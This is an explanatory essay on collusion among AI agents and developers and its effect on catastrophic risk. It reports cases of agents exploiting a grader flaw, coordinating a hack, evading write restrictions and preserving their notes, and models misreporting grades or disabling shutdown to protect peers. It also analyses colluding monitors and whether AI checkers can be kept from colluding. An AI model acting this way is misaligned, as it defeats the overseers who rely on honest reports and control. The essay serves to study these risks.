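# How collusion and coordination among AI systems and developers affect catastrophic risk

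## What do coordination and collusion mean, and how can they change catastrophic risk?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control, or comparable damage to society. AI agents can change that chance by working together, and so can frontier developers. Agents are AI models that use tools and have some freedom to choose how they carry out a task. They can divide up work, check each other, or help each other get around the rules. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. They can share safety findings or fix prices.

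### Coordination, cooperation and collusion

Coordination happens whenever two or more parties adjust their actions to one another, whether or not they communicate and whether or not the result is good. Drivers who all keep to the left are coordinating. Cooperation is a narrower term. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes it as agents seeking ways to "jointly improve their welfare". This covers only the welfare of those inside the group, so criminals who work together and students who swap answers in an exam are also cooperating.

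Collusion is cooperation that benefits those involved but harms someone they ought to serve or compete with. Colluding AI agents often harm their principals, the people or organisations they should be acting for, while colluding companies often harm their customers.

Whether a group is colluding depends on more than its conduct. An agreement between two firms is a cartel if it fixes a price, but a standard if it fixes the width of a plug. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses price wars to illustrate this. Sellers would all be better off if they ended a price war, but buyers benefit from it, so antitrust law forbids the sellers from agreeing to stop. Polluting companies can be stuck in the same way, each unwilling to clean up alone, but in their case the public loses when they fail to cooperate.

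A formal version exists. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, start from a definition that Foxabbott and colleagues proposed in 2023. Take two complete descriptions of how everyone behaves, a baseline $\pi$ and an alternative $\pi'$. The alternative is collusive relative to the baseline if every member $j$ of some group of two or more gains and every member $i$ of a separate group of victims loses:

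$$U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi).$$

$U$ is each party's utility, a number that measures how well things go by that party's own standards. The definition does not require secrecy, because the victims lose just as much when the parties act openly.

Whether a pact between developers to delay a release counts as collusion depends on the baseline used to judge it. Compared with open competition, the pact harms customers who would have had the product sooner. But if all developers would otherwise skimp on testing to get ahead, the pact may leave the public safer. People who agree on every fact about the pact can therefore still disagree about whether it is collusion.

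Rose and colleagues also object that nobody knows whether language models have coherent utilities, and that the victim may be outside the group of agents. In July 2026, for example, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board, by the count in Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR (2026) reported that agents coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face on the board. No agent lost anything, and it isn't obvious that any agent gained.

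So Rose and colleagues leave utility out of their definition. They say a group colludes if its members have communicated, even indirectly, and each then takes an action that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, classes as harmful. Ideally, they would also require that the messages caused the harm. Checking that means rerunning events without the messages, which an investigator often can't do, so the definition requires only correlation. As a result, two agents that exchange messages and then misbehave for unrelated reasons can count as colluding.

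Collusion doesn't need an explicit agreement. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) separates explicit collusion, through meetings or written deals, from tacit collusion, which develops as each party learns how the others respond. Public signals can partly replace secret meetings. The European Commission found that container shipping companies were signalling price rises through public announcements, and made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions.

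The distinction between explicit and tacit coordination may not hold for AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that two agents' choices can match because of a common cause, and copies of one model share all their training.

### Four cases

The two kinds of group and two kinds of outcome make four cases. The July 2026 hack is an example of the harmful case for AI systems. To illustrate the helpful case, Dafoe and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. A second car will make room only if the first commits to moving on rather than staying in its lane. If the first car can make that commitment believable, both cars gain without necessarily harming anyone else. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) considers much higher stakes and argues that AIs that cooperate well should be better at restraining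 power-seeking ones. This is a conjecture, and the same skill would also help AIs work together against their overseers.

Harmful cooperation between AI developers could resemble a cartel in an older industry. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for a long-running cartel that coordinated the prices of medium and heavy trucks, according to Idowu and colleagues. AI developers could also coordinate prices, or agree to keep quiet about a flaw that all their models share.

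Helpful coordination between developers can look similar to the harmful kind from outside. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Here too, rivals were being careful about what to publish. But they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, and they said they had looked for weaknesses to give defenders time to act. This is the companies' own account. If it is accurate, the delay protected the same people who had to wait for the details. Calls in September 2026 for developers to slow down together aimed at helpful cooperation on a far larger scale.

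### Probability and severity

A catastrophe has a probability and a severity, and cooperation can push them in opposite directions.

Suppose ten developers each run their own system for catching dangerous behaviour in their models. Each system has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. (The numbers are invented.) The chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, and a failure nearly always hits a single company. If the ten pool their research and all adopt the best system any of them has found, which has a 1% chance of failing, the yearly chance of a failure drops from about 18% to 1%. But a single flaw would then disable the safeguard at all ten companies at once, so a failure would be about ten times as large.

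Pooling halves the expected number of company failures, from 0.2 to 0.1 a year, but its effect on the chance of catastrophe depends on how many failures society can absorb. If a failure at one company is enough for a catastrophe, pooling makes catastrophe much less likely. If society can absorb one failure but not ten together, pooling raises the chance of catastrophe from practically zero to 1%. Ten companies failing together is an example of correlated failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they share a cause, so having many of them protects less than it seems to. The arithmetic is the same when the safeguards are AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

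### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In a February 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI systems into three types, based on whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and how much the agents' objectives overlap.

Miscoordination is when agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal. In the report's own experiment, two GPT-3.5 models had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. One had further training on American driving conventions, which call for yielding to the right, and the other on Indian conventions, which call for yielding to the left. Together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training.

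Conflict is a failure to cooperate among parties whose goals partly differ. It leaves them with an outcome that could be improved for at least one party without making any other worse off. In GovSim, a 2024 test in which language models shared fisheries, pastures and a limit on pollution, the best of 15 models kept the shared resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

Collusion differs from miscoordination and conflict because the agents succeed in cooperating, but in a way that someone else does not want. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at predicting each other, but they warn that more capable models may make conflict and collusion worse. Training AI systems to cooperate better therefore cannot be relied on to reduce all three problems.

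Dafoe and colleagues still think the bet is good on balance, provided the gains are large and widely spread. They argue that more cooperation helps the cooperators by definition, while gains in the ability to threaten and coerce tend to cancel out when everybody has them. This seems plausible to me as a claim about average welfare, but catastrophic risk concerns the worst outcomes, which can get worse even as the average improves.

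The taxonomy adds seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures:

- information asymmetries, where private information leads to deception or failed bargains;
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections alters the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training and competition favour bad behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between systems that adapt to each other;
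- commitment and trust, where parties miss shared gains because they can't make believable promises, or make believable threats;
- emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that a group has and its members lack;
- multi-agent security, meaning attacks and weaknesses that arise only with many agents.

In February 2025, seventeen months before the Hugging Face hack, the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the taxonomy in *New Report* and judged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

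### Games played once

Game theory can describe when parties will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two parties each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the payoffs for one party; the other's are symmetric.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $R = 3$ | $S = 0$ |
| **Defect** | $T = 5$ | $P = 1$ |

$T$ is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, $R$ the reward for mutual cooperation, $P$ the punishment for mutual defection, and $S$ the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever $T > R > P > S$. With $T = 5$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

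Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote, apply this to AI development. A developer cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety and responsible development, and defects if it lets its investment fall below that level to move faster. Developers that cooperate in this sense can still compete as hard as they like on everything else.

The assurance game, or stag hunt, looks similar but behaves very differently. Two hunters can catch a stag together, worth 4 to each, or either can catch a hare alone, worth 3. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Neither has a reason to betray a partner who is hunting the stag, since 4 beats 3, but either may choose the hare if they doubt the partner will turn up. If a hunter thinks the partner will turn up with probability $q$, hunting the stag has an expected value of $4q$, so it is worth trying only when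 $q$ is at least 3/4. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares.

If each developer would gladly be careful as long as the others were, they are in a stag hunt, and good evidence about what the others are doing may be enough for them to cooperate. If each would still rather cut corners while the others were careful, that evidence won't help, and only a change in the payoffs will. Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies would prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society, so developers could be in a stag hunt. However, they worked for one of these companies, and they mostly analyse companies as if profit were the only motive, as a worst case.

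When a game has several stable outcomes, the parties need some way to choose the same one. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested they could use a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone and that everyone expects to stand out to the others. For example, two people who have lost each other in a station may both go to the big clock without exchanging a message. Copies of one AI model ought to be unusually good at this, since whatever stands out to one will probably stand out to the rest. The driving experiment fits that guess, because the models without the extra training, which had no conflicting conventions to follow, rarely got in each other's way.

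### Games played again and again

In a repeated game, the same parties interact over multiple rounds, so they can reward or punish each other for earlier conduct. This can sustain cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma. The simplest strategy for doing so is the grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other side defects, then defects forever.

Let $\delta$, the discount factor, be the weight a party puts on the next round's payoff compared with this round's. It lies between 0 and 1. It also absorbs the chance that there is no next round: if the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, even a perfectly patient party has a $\delta$ of 0.9. Against a grim trigger, cooperating for ever is worth

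$$R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\delta}.$$

Defecting now brings $T$ once and $P$ ever after, which is worth

$$T + \delta P + \delta^2 P + \dots = T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}.$$

Cooperation lasts if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by $1-\delta$ gives $R \ge T - \delta(T-P)$, and so

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating. With $T=5$, $R=3$ and $P=1$, the threshold is $2/4 = 0.5$. At 0.5, cooperating and cheating are both worth 6. At 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and cheating is worth 9.

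This assumes that the other side notices the cheating after one round. If noticing takes $k$ rounds, the cheater collects $T$ in each of them and the condition becomes $\delta^k \ge (T-R)/(T-P)$. With the same payoffs and a delay of four rounds, $\delta$ has to be at least 0.84. Slow detection can therefore prevent cooperation between players who are patient enough to sustain it when detection is fast. Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because defecting forever is also stable at any $\delta$.

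The inequality does not include effects on outsiders, so it applies equally to a price cartel, a conspiracy of agents and a safety agreement between developers. It closely matches the conditions under which Idowu and colleagues say cartels last: few members who meet repeatedly and can see each other's behaviour, clear mutual gains, and a believable punishment for cheats.

The repeated-game account of collusion fits AI agents less well than firms. If models have no coherent utilities, their payoffs are guesswork, and an agent that runs for a single task may have no next round. Agents with the same goal also don't need a threat of punishment to keep cooperating.

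Cooperation among developers is most vulnerable to a low $\delta$, which means that future rounds count for little. Askell and colleagues note that very fast progress would make responsible development more like a game played once. A company that expects the next model to determine who wins has little reason to fear retaliation afterwards.

Antitrust authorities already change these quantities to break up cooperation. Leniency programmes raise $T$. For example, the truck maker MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel it belonged to. Sealed bids raise $k$, because a cartel member can undercut the others without their noticing at once. A safety agreement instead needs fast detection and little to gain from cheating. But developers who can watch each other closely enough to keep a safety agreement may be able to keep a price agreement too.

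## How could cooperating AI systems cause more harm than one acting alone?

As AI models get more capable, their work gets harder for people to check, so developers have other models do some of the checking. Hammond and colleagues point out that many promising ideas for making advanced AI safe rely on AI systems not cooperating with each other. A checker that cooperates with the system it checks no longer works as a safeguard. Cooperating agents can also do things that none of them could do alone. They can pool what they learn, continue each other's unfinished work, accept losses for the group's sake, or each supply a harmless-looking piece of something harmful.

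### Checkers that collude

Suppose five AI checkers review everything an AI agent does, and each misses 20% of bad actions. (The numbers here and in the later calculations are invented.) If their misses are independent, a bad action gets past all five with probability $0.2^5 = 0.00032$, or 0.032%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all five collude with the agent and let everything through. The joint miss rate becomes

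$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.00032 \approx 0.0503,$$

which is about 5%, some 157 times higher.

Adding more checkers barely helps. With $n$ checkers that each miss a share $m$ of bad actions, and a probability $c$ that they all collude, the joint miss rate is

$$c + (1-c)\,m^n.$$

Adding checkers reduces only the chance that they all miss a problem independently, so the total miss rate never falls below $c$, the chance that they collude. If that chance is 5%, going from five checkers to ten lowers the miss rate from 5.03% to 5.00%, while halving the chance of collusion lowers it to about 2.5%. Two checkers that never collude and err independently would have a miss rate of 4%, which is lower than any number of checkers with a 5% chance of colluding could reach.

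This assumes that $c$ stays the same as $n$ grows. If collusion requires a deal, each extra checker is another party that might refuse, so $c$ should fall. If the checkers are copies of one model, whatever leads one to collude will probably lead the others to as well. The researchers Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how low developers could keep $c$ among very capable systems.

Collusion among AI checkers mainly raises the probability of a catastrophe, because more bad actions get through. It also makes a catastrophe more severe if the same checkers guard many places at once.

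### Shared error without collusion

The formula also works if $c$ is the share of bad actions that every checker misses because of a shared blind spot. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven model families. Each model separately judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the right answer was taken to be the majority verdict of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

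Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective independent votes. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

With $k=9$ and $\bar\phi=0.391$, the nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates should have reached about 94%. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, but the judges still often made the same ones.

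Many language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

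Buying checkers from different companies helps less than one might hope. In the same data, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement on errors by only 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that the mistakes of more accurate models overlap more, using a measure that corrects for accuracy.

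*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nobody has established the cause, but the paper suggests overlapping training data as one reason. Other possible reasons are the models' similar designs and similar training on human feedback. Copies of a single model share all three. Hammond and colleagues expect such copies to be common, because frontier models cost so much to train that many agents will probably run on a few of them.

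### Telling collusion from shared error

Errors shared between AI models can look like favouritism. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model mark the answers of other models. It judged a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Such a result doesn't require the judge to favour related models. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one will accept it from any model, and that similar models make similar mistakes.

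A list of missed offences therefore can't establish collusion. Better evidence comes from changing the situation and seeing whether the misses change with it:

- **Knowledge.** Show the checker the same fault when nothing depends on its answer. If it still misses the fault, it probably has a blind spot.
- **Identity.** Keep the work the same but change whose work it appears to be. A blind spot shouldn't depend on the name at the top.
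- **Communication.** Cut the channel between the agent and the checker. If the misses stop, messages were probably causing them. If they continue, copies of one model might still be coordinating without messages.
- **Observation.** Compare cases where the checker thinks someone is watching with cases where it thinks nobody is. Only deliberate misses have a reason to respond.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade another AI system that would be shut down if it failed. Based on the data, an honest grade would have been a fail. All eight models sometimes protected the other system without being told to, for example by misreporting results or disabling the shutdown. They did so more often for systems with a record of good cooperation.

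*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a 2026 replication, examined the written reasoning of a model called Kimi K2.5 in cases where it had disobeyed instructions to save a peer. In 99% of them, the reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification, so ignorance doesn't explain the behavior well. Solidarity among AIs doesn't explain it well either, because when the replication replaced the AI system with a human employee facing dismissal, four models protected the human about as much.

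So these models seem generally reluctant to get others fired or shut down, and the protected system does not have to cooperate. This still raises $c$ for an overseer who needs honest grades, but the remedy is different. Differently trained checkers can help with a blind spot, while a checker that knowingly lies needs different motives.

### Pooled skills, discoveries and computing power

Suppose a harmful project needs three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any given one. A lone agent makes all three with a probability of one in a million. Among 100 agents that share nothing, the chance that any single agent has all three is about one in 10,000. If the 100 agents share everything, they need only make each discovery once between them, and the probability is

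$$(1-0.99^{100})^3 \approx 0.25.$$

Pooling makes the project about 2,500 times likelier to succeed without making any agent smarter.

When a project needs only one discovery, pooling raises the severity of the harm by letting more agents use that discovery. The probability that at least one agent makes it is 63% with or without pooling.

In a Google DeepMind study that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472*, researchers gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical problems and told them not to cheat. The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. Then one found a flaw in the automatic grader. A shared library displayed every accepted solution, so other agents could copy the trick, and the grader accepted bogus solutions to the remaining 34 problems within 27 minutes.

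Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated, and 62 never learned that the flaw existed. The cheats didn't need any loyalty to each other. Problems left the pool once solved, so honest agents kept losing them to cheats, and five of the 14 joined in after first hesitating. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers had set out to study how a swarm collaborates, so these figures come from a single run that wasn't designed to measure them.

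Agents have also pooled their work without being given a shared library. In June 2026, OpenAI agents on a web-lookup task were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to post on an obscure German wiki, where they exchanged answers and advice on getting around their restrictions. Clark reports that researchers counted 18,000 posts. The agents in the July 2026 incident went further and shared working tools and access to outside computers.

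Anthropic's Frontier Red Team wrote in 2026 that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. So for now, pooling should help most with work that splits easily into separate pieces.

### Projects that outlive their agents

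A limit on how long an agent can run also limits what it can do. Cooperation weakens this limit, because an agent that is running out of time can leave notes so that another agent can continue the work. Greenblatt describes a case from July 2026 in which one agent handed its research to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget.

Inheritance also makes a project harder to stop, because it gives the agents the kind of redundancy that the five checkers were meant to give the overseers. Suppose the operators have a 90% chance of catching each agent involved. A lone agent's project survives 10% of the time. If 20 agents each know enough to carry on, and the operators catch or miss each one independently, at least one remains 88% of the time.

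The wiki agents tried to preserve their records. In a September 2026 timeline, the software developer Simon Willison notes that on June 19 they noticed a moderator deleting their pages, made backup copies and posted a notice saying where to look. Activity fell to zero three days later, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down. The backups could survive a moderator's deletions, but they were useless without agents to read them. Operators who can stop every agent at once, and then wipe the notes, remove most of the advantage.

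Inheritance mainly raises severity, since a longer project has more time to do damage. It also raises the probability of any harm that would take longer than a single agent's run to cause.

### Agents that bear costs for the group

Some information is valuable to a group but not worth getting for any one member. Suppose running an experiment will make an agent fail its own task but raise each of 100 other agents' chances of success by 5 percentage points. On average, the group gains five successes and loses at most one. If every agent cares only about its own task, none will run the experiment. If a few are willing to fail their own tasks, the group can get the information, and harmful projects that depend on it become more likely to succeed.

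Some agents in July 2026 ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk, but Greenblatt's account suggests that they often had little to lose. Several believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and one reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero". This is weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than an agent giving up a task it expected to pass would be.

Agents that are willing to sacrifice themselves make a conspiracy harder to break up, even if they lose little by doing so. Leniency programmes work on cartels because each member would rather save itself than protect the others. An agent that cares about the group's success is less tempted to defect, and the threat of shutdown does little to deter an agent that is already willing to end its own run.

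### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Checks on individual actions can miss harm that results only from the actions combined. Someone with a harmful plan can divide it into steps and give each to a different agent. Each agent carries out what looks like an ordinary request, without seeing the whole plan. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which a hacking group split a cyber campaign among sub-agents to get past safeguards. One lesson Anderson draws is that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member is safe on its own.

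AI systems can cause harm together without anyone planning it. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how well the model could answer factual questions about the original using the new version. It answered about 96% correctly at first and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. An editor who compared only neighbouring versions could easily miss a loss of roughly 6% per step.

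Rose and colleagues' definition of collusion would not cover either case if no single action looks harmful to an outsider. Making each agent more honest may not help much if none of them can see the whole task. Someone has to monitor the agents' combined actions, as Hammond and colleagues recommend for networks of AI systems. Without that monitoring, splitting a task makes it more likely to get past the checks. Because AI systems are so easy to copy, the number of pieces can be very large, and so can the resulting harm.

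### When cooperation lowers the risk

Cooperation between AI systems can also prevent a catastrophe. Hammond and colleagues note that AI agents already recommend actions to commanders in battle. Rivals can end up in a fight that both would have given something up to avoid, because neither knows the other's strength or aims and each demands more than the other will accept. Evidence of their strength and aims could let them settle, but revealing it may make a side more vulnerable. AI systems might handle this problem better than people, since they could inspect each other's code and agree to reveal private information only under conditions that protect whoever reveals it.

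The similarity that makes a panel of AI checkers less reliable could also help AI systems cooperate. Suppose an agent in the earlier prisoner's dilemma thinks a similar opponent will match its move with probability $r$, whichever move it makes. Its expected payoff is then $3r$ if it cooperates and $r + 5(1-r)$ if it defects. Cooperating is better once $r$ exceeds 5/7, or about 71%, even in a game played only once.

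This reasoning belongs to evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Critics reply that the agent's choice doesn't cause its opponent's move, so defecting still gives it a better result whatever the opponent does. If AI systems do reason this way, two copies could coordinate to avoid a war, or to deceive a shared overseer without exchanging a message.

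An AI system that reports another's misconduct lowers the risk more directly. In the DeepMind study, 24 of the 100 agents refused to cheat and protested, for example by filing bug reports, warning others or proposing fixes to the grader. All 100 ran the same model and were given the same instruction not to cheat, so copies of one model don't always act alike. If five such agents saw misconduct and each independently had a 24% chance of reporting it, at least one would do so about 75% of the time.

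The reports didn't stop the cheating. Clark notes that nobody was monitoring the complaints channel in real time, and that the agents couldn't dispute a false solution or remove it from the library. In July 2026, no agent alerted a human in the transcripts that Greenblatt and two METR staff searched.

Idowu and colleagues propose building in ways to report collusion. Agents could earn a bounty for accusations that an overseer confirms, or separate agents could have the sole job of looking for collusion. These informers don't have to be right every time, because a moderate chance of exposure may be enough to deter colluders. Confirmation matters because a bounty for every accusation would reward false ones.

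*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* tested agents on staged cases of misconduct and found that the rate of reporting to outsiders varied widely between model families and fell as tasks became more complex. The agents sent these reports without the user's instruction or knowledge, so an operator who wants agents to report misconduct by other agents has to decide whom they may tell.

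## Can advanced AI systems be kept from colluding?

Adding checkers can't reduce a panel's miss rate below $c$, the chance that they all collude, so the panel's reliability depends heavily on how small developers can make $c$. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks they can make it very small, even for systems far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades, expects $c$ to approach 1 as systems get smarter.

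If Drexler is right, people could use superintelligent systems for AI safety work before knowing how to make any one of them trustworthy, but if Yudkowsky is right, using several such systems together would protect people little more than using one.

### Drexler's argument

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, wrote about oracles, meaning AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle might give deceptive answers in pursuit of a goal that nobody meant it to have. Other oracles could check its answers, but the familiar objection is that the checkers would join the deception. His argument that they needn't runs roughly like this:

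1. Developers can build several separate systems that answer questions at a superintelligent level, and can control what information each one receives.
2. Collusion gets harder as the systems become more numerous and more varied, know less about their situation, and have more to fear from a single defector.
3. Developers can arrange all of this, and have ordinary engineering reasons to do so.
4. A system clever enough to plot is also clever enough to realise that plotting under these conditions is risky or hopeless.
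5. So developers can get trustworthy answers from a group of systems without trusting any member of it.

Premise 4 comes from a footnote about the worst case, in which nearly isolated systems deduce that similar systems exist and decide to collude with them. Drexler replies that the isolated systems would also deduce that there are systems unlike them, including judges and competitors.

The original report lists five pairs of conditions. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) has six, with communication as the addition.

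| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Ordinary reason to prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Competing proposals give better answers |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector ruins it | Varied critics catch more bad answers |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Proposers and critics have different jobs |
| Free communication | Few, narrow channels | Parts depend on each other less |
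| Repeated decisions that everyone can observe | One-off decisions, mostly unobserved | A fixed model gives stable results |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Each system knows only part of it | Each task needs only some of the information |

The first two conditions depend on each other. Suppose each of 20 critics has a 90% chance of joining a conspiracy, independently of the rest. (The numbers in this section are invented.) If one objection is enough to stop a plan, the conspiracy needs all 20 critics, and the chance of that is only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If the majority decides, the conspiracy succeeds more than 99.99% of the time. Having many critics therefore helps only when a few defectors can stop the plan.

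Coups are closer to the majority case, since plotters need only a critical mass. That may be one reason authoritarian rulers keep their inner circles small. When a commenter raised this as a counterexample, Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among humans, and that developers can deliberately make AI systems different from each other.

But if each of the 20 critics has a veto and wrongly objects to 2% of good plans, about a third of good plans get held up, assuming the critics' mistakes are independent. Someone then has to sort the mistaken objections from the valid ones.

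Differences between AI systems make it harder for them to agree to collude, because terms that suit one may not suit another. These differences also give some systems a reason to break an agreement. Opposed goals can have a similar effect to the bounty for exposing colluders that Idowu and colleagues propose, though Drexler's list doesn't include such a bounty. A critic whose goal is to find faults does better by exposing a bad proposal than by approving it.

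Limiting what AI systems can send each other makes it hard for them to agree on who does what. If a critic system receives only the proposer system's finished answer, in a strict format, the proposer has little room to include a private message. Systems without a shared clock would also struggle to time a joint action.

Rewards and punishments can sustain cooperation in a repeated game, but one-off decisions remove them. A developer can make each decision one-off by running the same frozen model afresh on every question, so that it has no memory of whether a critic cooperated last time. Collusion is also harder for a system that can't tell a test from real use, or which critics will read its answer, because it has to find a lie that works in every case.

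The 2025 version places these conditions inside an "agency architecture", which resembles a human organisation. Suppose a government wants to protect its power grid. Competing models draft plans and criticise each other's drafts. People choose a plan, with advice from systems that compete to point out problems. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, while other systems monitor the budget and milestones and report to people. Drexler doesn't think that this organisation, or any part of it, amounts to "a superintelligent AI".

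### Yudkowsky's reply

In a 2022 exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky imagined 20 entities much smarter than any human, all of which would do better by cooperating with each other than by defecting. He called it hubris to think that people could get them to defect anyway. Even if their goals differ, he expects them to cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

Yudkowsky's argument relies on the systems being able to predict each other. Suppose two systems play the earlier prisoner's dilemma only once. System B cooperates only if it predicts that system A will cooperate, and its predictions are right with probability $p$. As with the two similar agents earlier, cooperating is worth $3p$ to A and defecting is worth $5-4p$, so cooperating is better once $p$ exceeds about 71%. At 95% accuracy, cooperating is worth 2.85 and defecting 1.2. If A also cooperates only with partners that it predicts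 will cooperate, each system has a reason to be the kind that the other expects to cooperate, even if they never exchange a message, make a promise or meet again.

Here, though, B doesn't have to resemble A to predict it. That weakens Drexler's third condition, because making systems different does little to stop collusion if they can predict each other anyway.

The same formula explains why Yudkowsky expects the systems to leave people out. If a human overseer's predictions of A are no better than a coin toss, $p$ is 0.5. Cooperating with the overseer is then worth 1.5 to A, and defecting is worth 3. An overseer who can't tell a trustworthy system from a treacherous one will treat them the same, so a system gains nothing by being trustworthy. Yudkowsky adds that people who could predict these systems well wouldn't need to play 20 of them off against each other, because they could negotiate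 with one or build one they knew would cooperate.

The objection to evidential decision theory applies here too, because A's choice can't change a prediction that B has already made. An agent that reasons this way will defect, and a good predictor will foresee that and defect too. The argument works only if A chooses as if its decision also determined what an accurate predictor would have concluded about it. Logical decision theory, a family of theories that Yudkowsky helped to develop, recommends choosing this way, but nobody knows whether training will produce systems that do.

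Predictions can also become circular, with A's prediction of B depending on B's prediction of A. AI systems can avoid this if they can read each other's code. In the simplest version, a program cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own, which it can check by comparing the text. Programs with different code need a more sophisticated method, which a developer can make harder to use by hiding each program's code from the others.

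Yudkowsky also gives an example that doesn't depend on unusual decision theory. One AI, which designs tiny machines, secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second AI, which checks the designs, secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The first AI hides in its design the code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two. The checker is clever enough to find the code and understand the offer, so it approves the design.

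It is hard to stop a designer and a checker from colluding by restricting communication, because the checker has to read the design to do its job. More checkers would help if the designer had to satisfy all of them and couldn't tell what each one's goals were. Rejecting designs that nobody can explain would also help. Drexler is willing to let models exchange messages that people can't interpret while they develop a proposal, but wants evaluators to favour proposals with clear explanations that survive scrutiny.

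Yudkowsky also objects that AI systems checking each other for deception would have to think about minds, adversaries and deception, the subjects he would most like a dangerous system to know nothing about. He thinks it is safer to build one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds, though he doesn't expect that to work either.

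### How much proof does each side need?

Drexler didn't think the example of the 20 entities was relevant to his proposal. "Dismissing promising approaches calls for something like a theorem", he wrote, and he complained of "handwaving about generic 'smart entities'". He had already quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2015 that the case for robust collusion rested on many assumptions that nobody had set out.

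Drexler claims that some arrangements of highly capable systems would resist collusion. He therefore demands that critics show every arrangement fails, because another example of failure wouldn't refute his claim.

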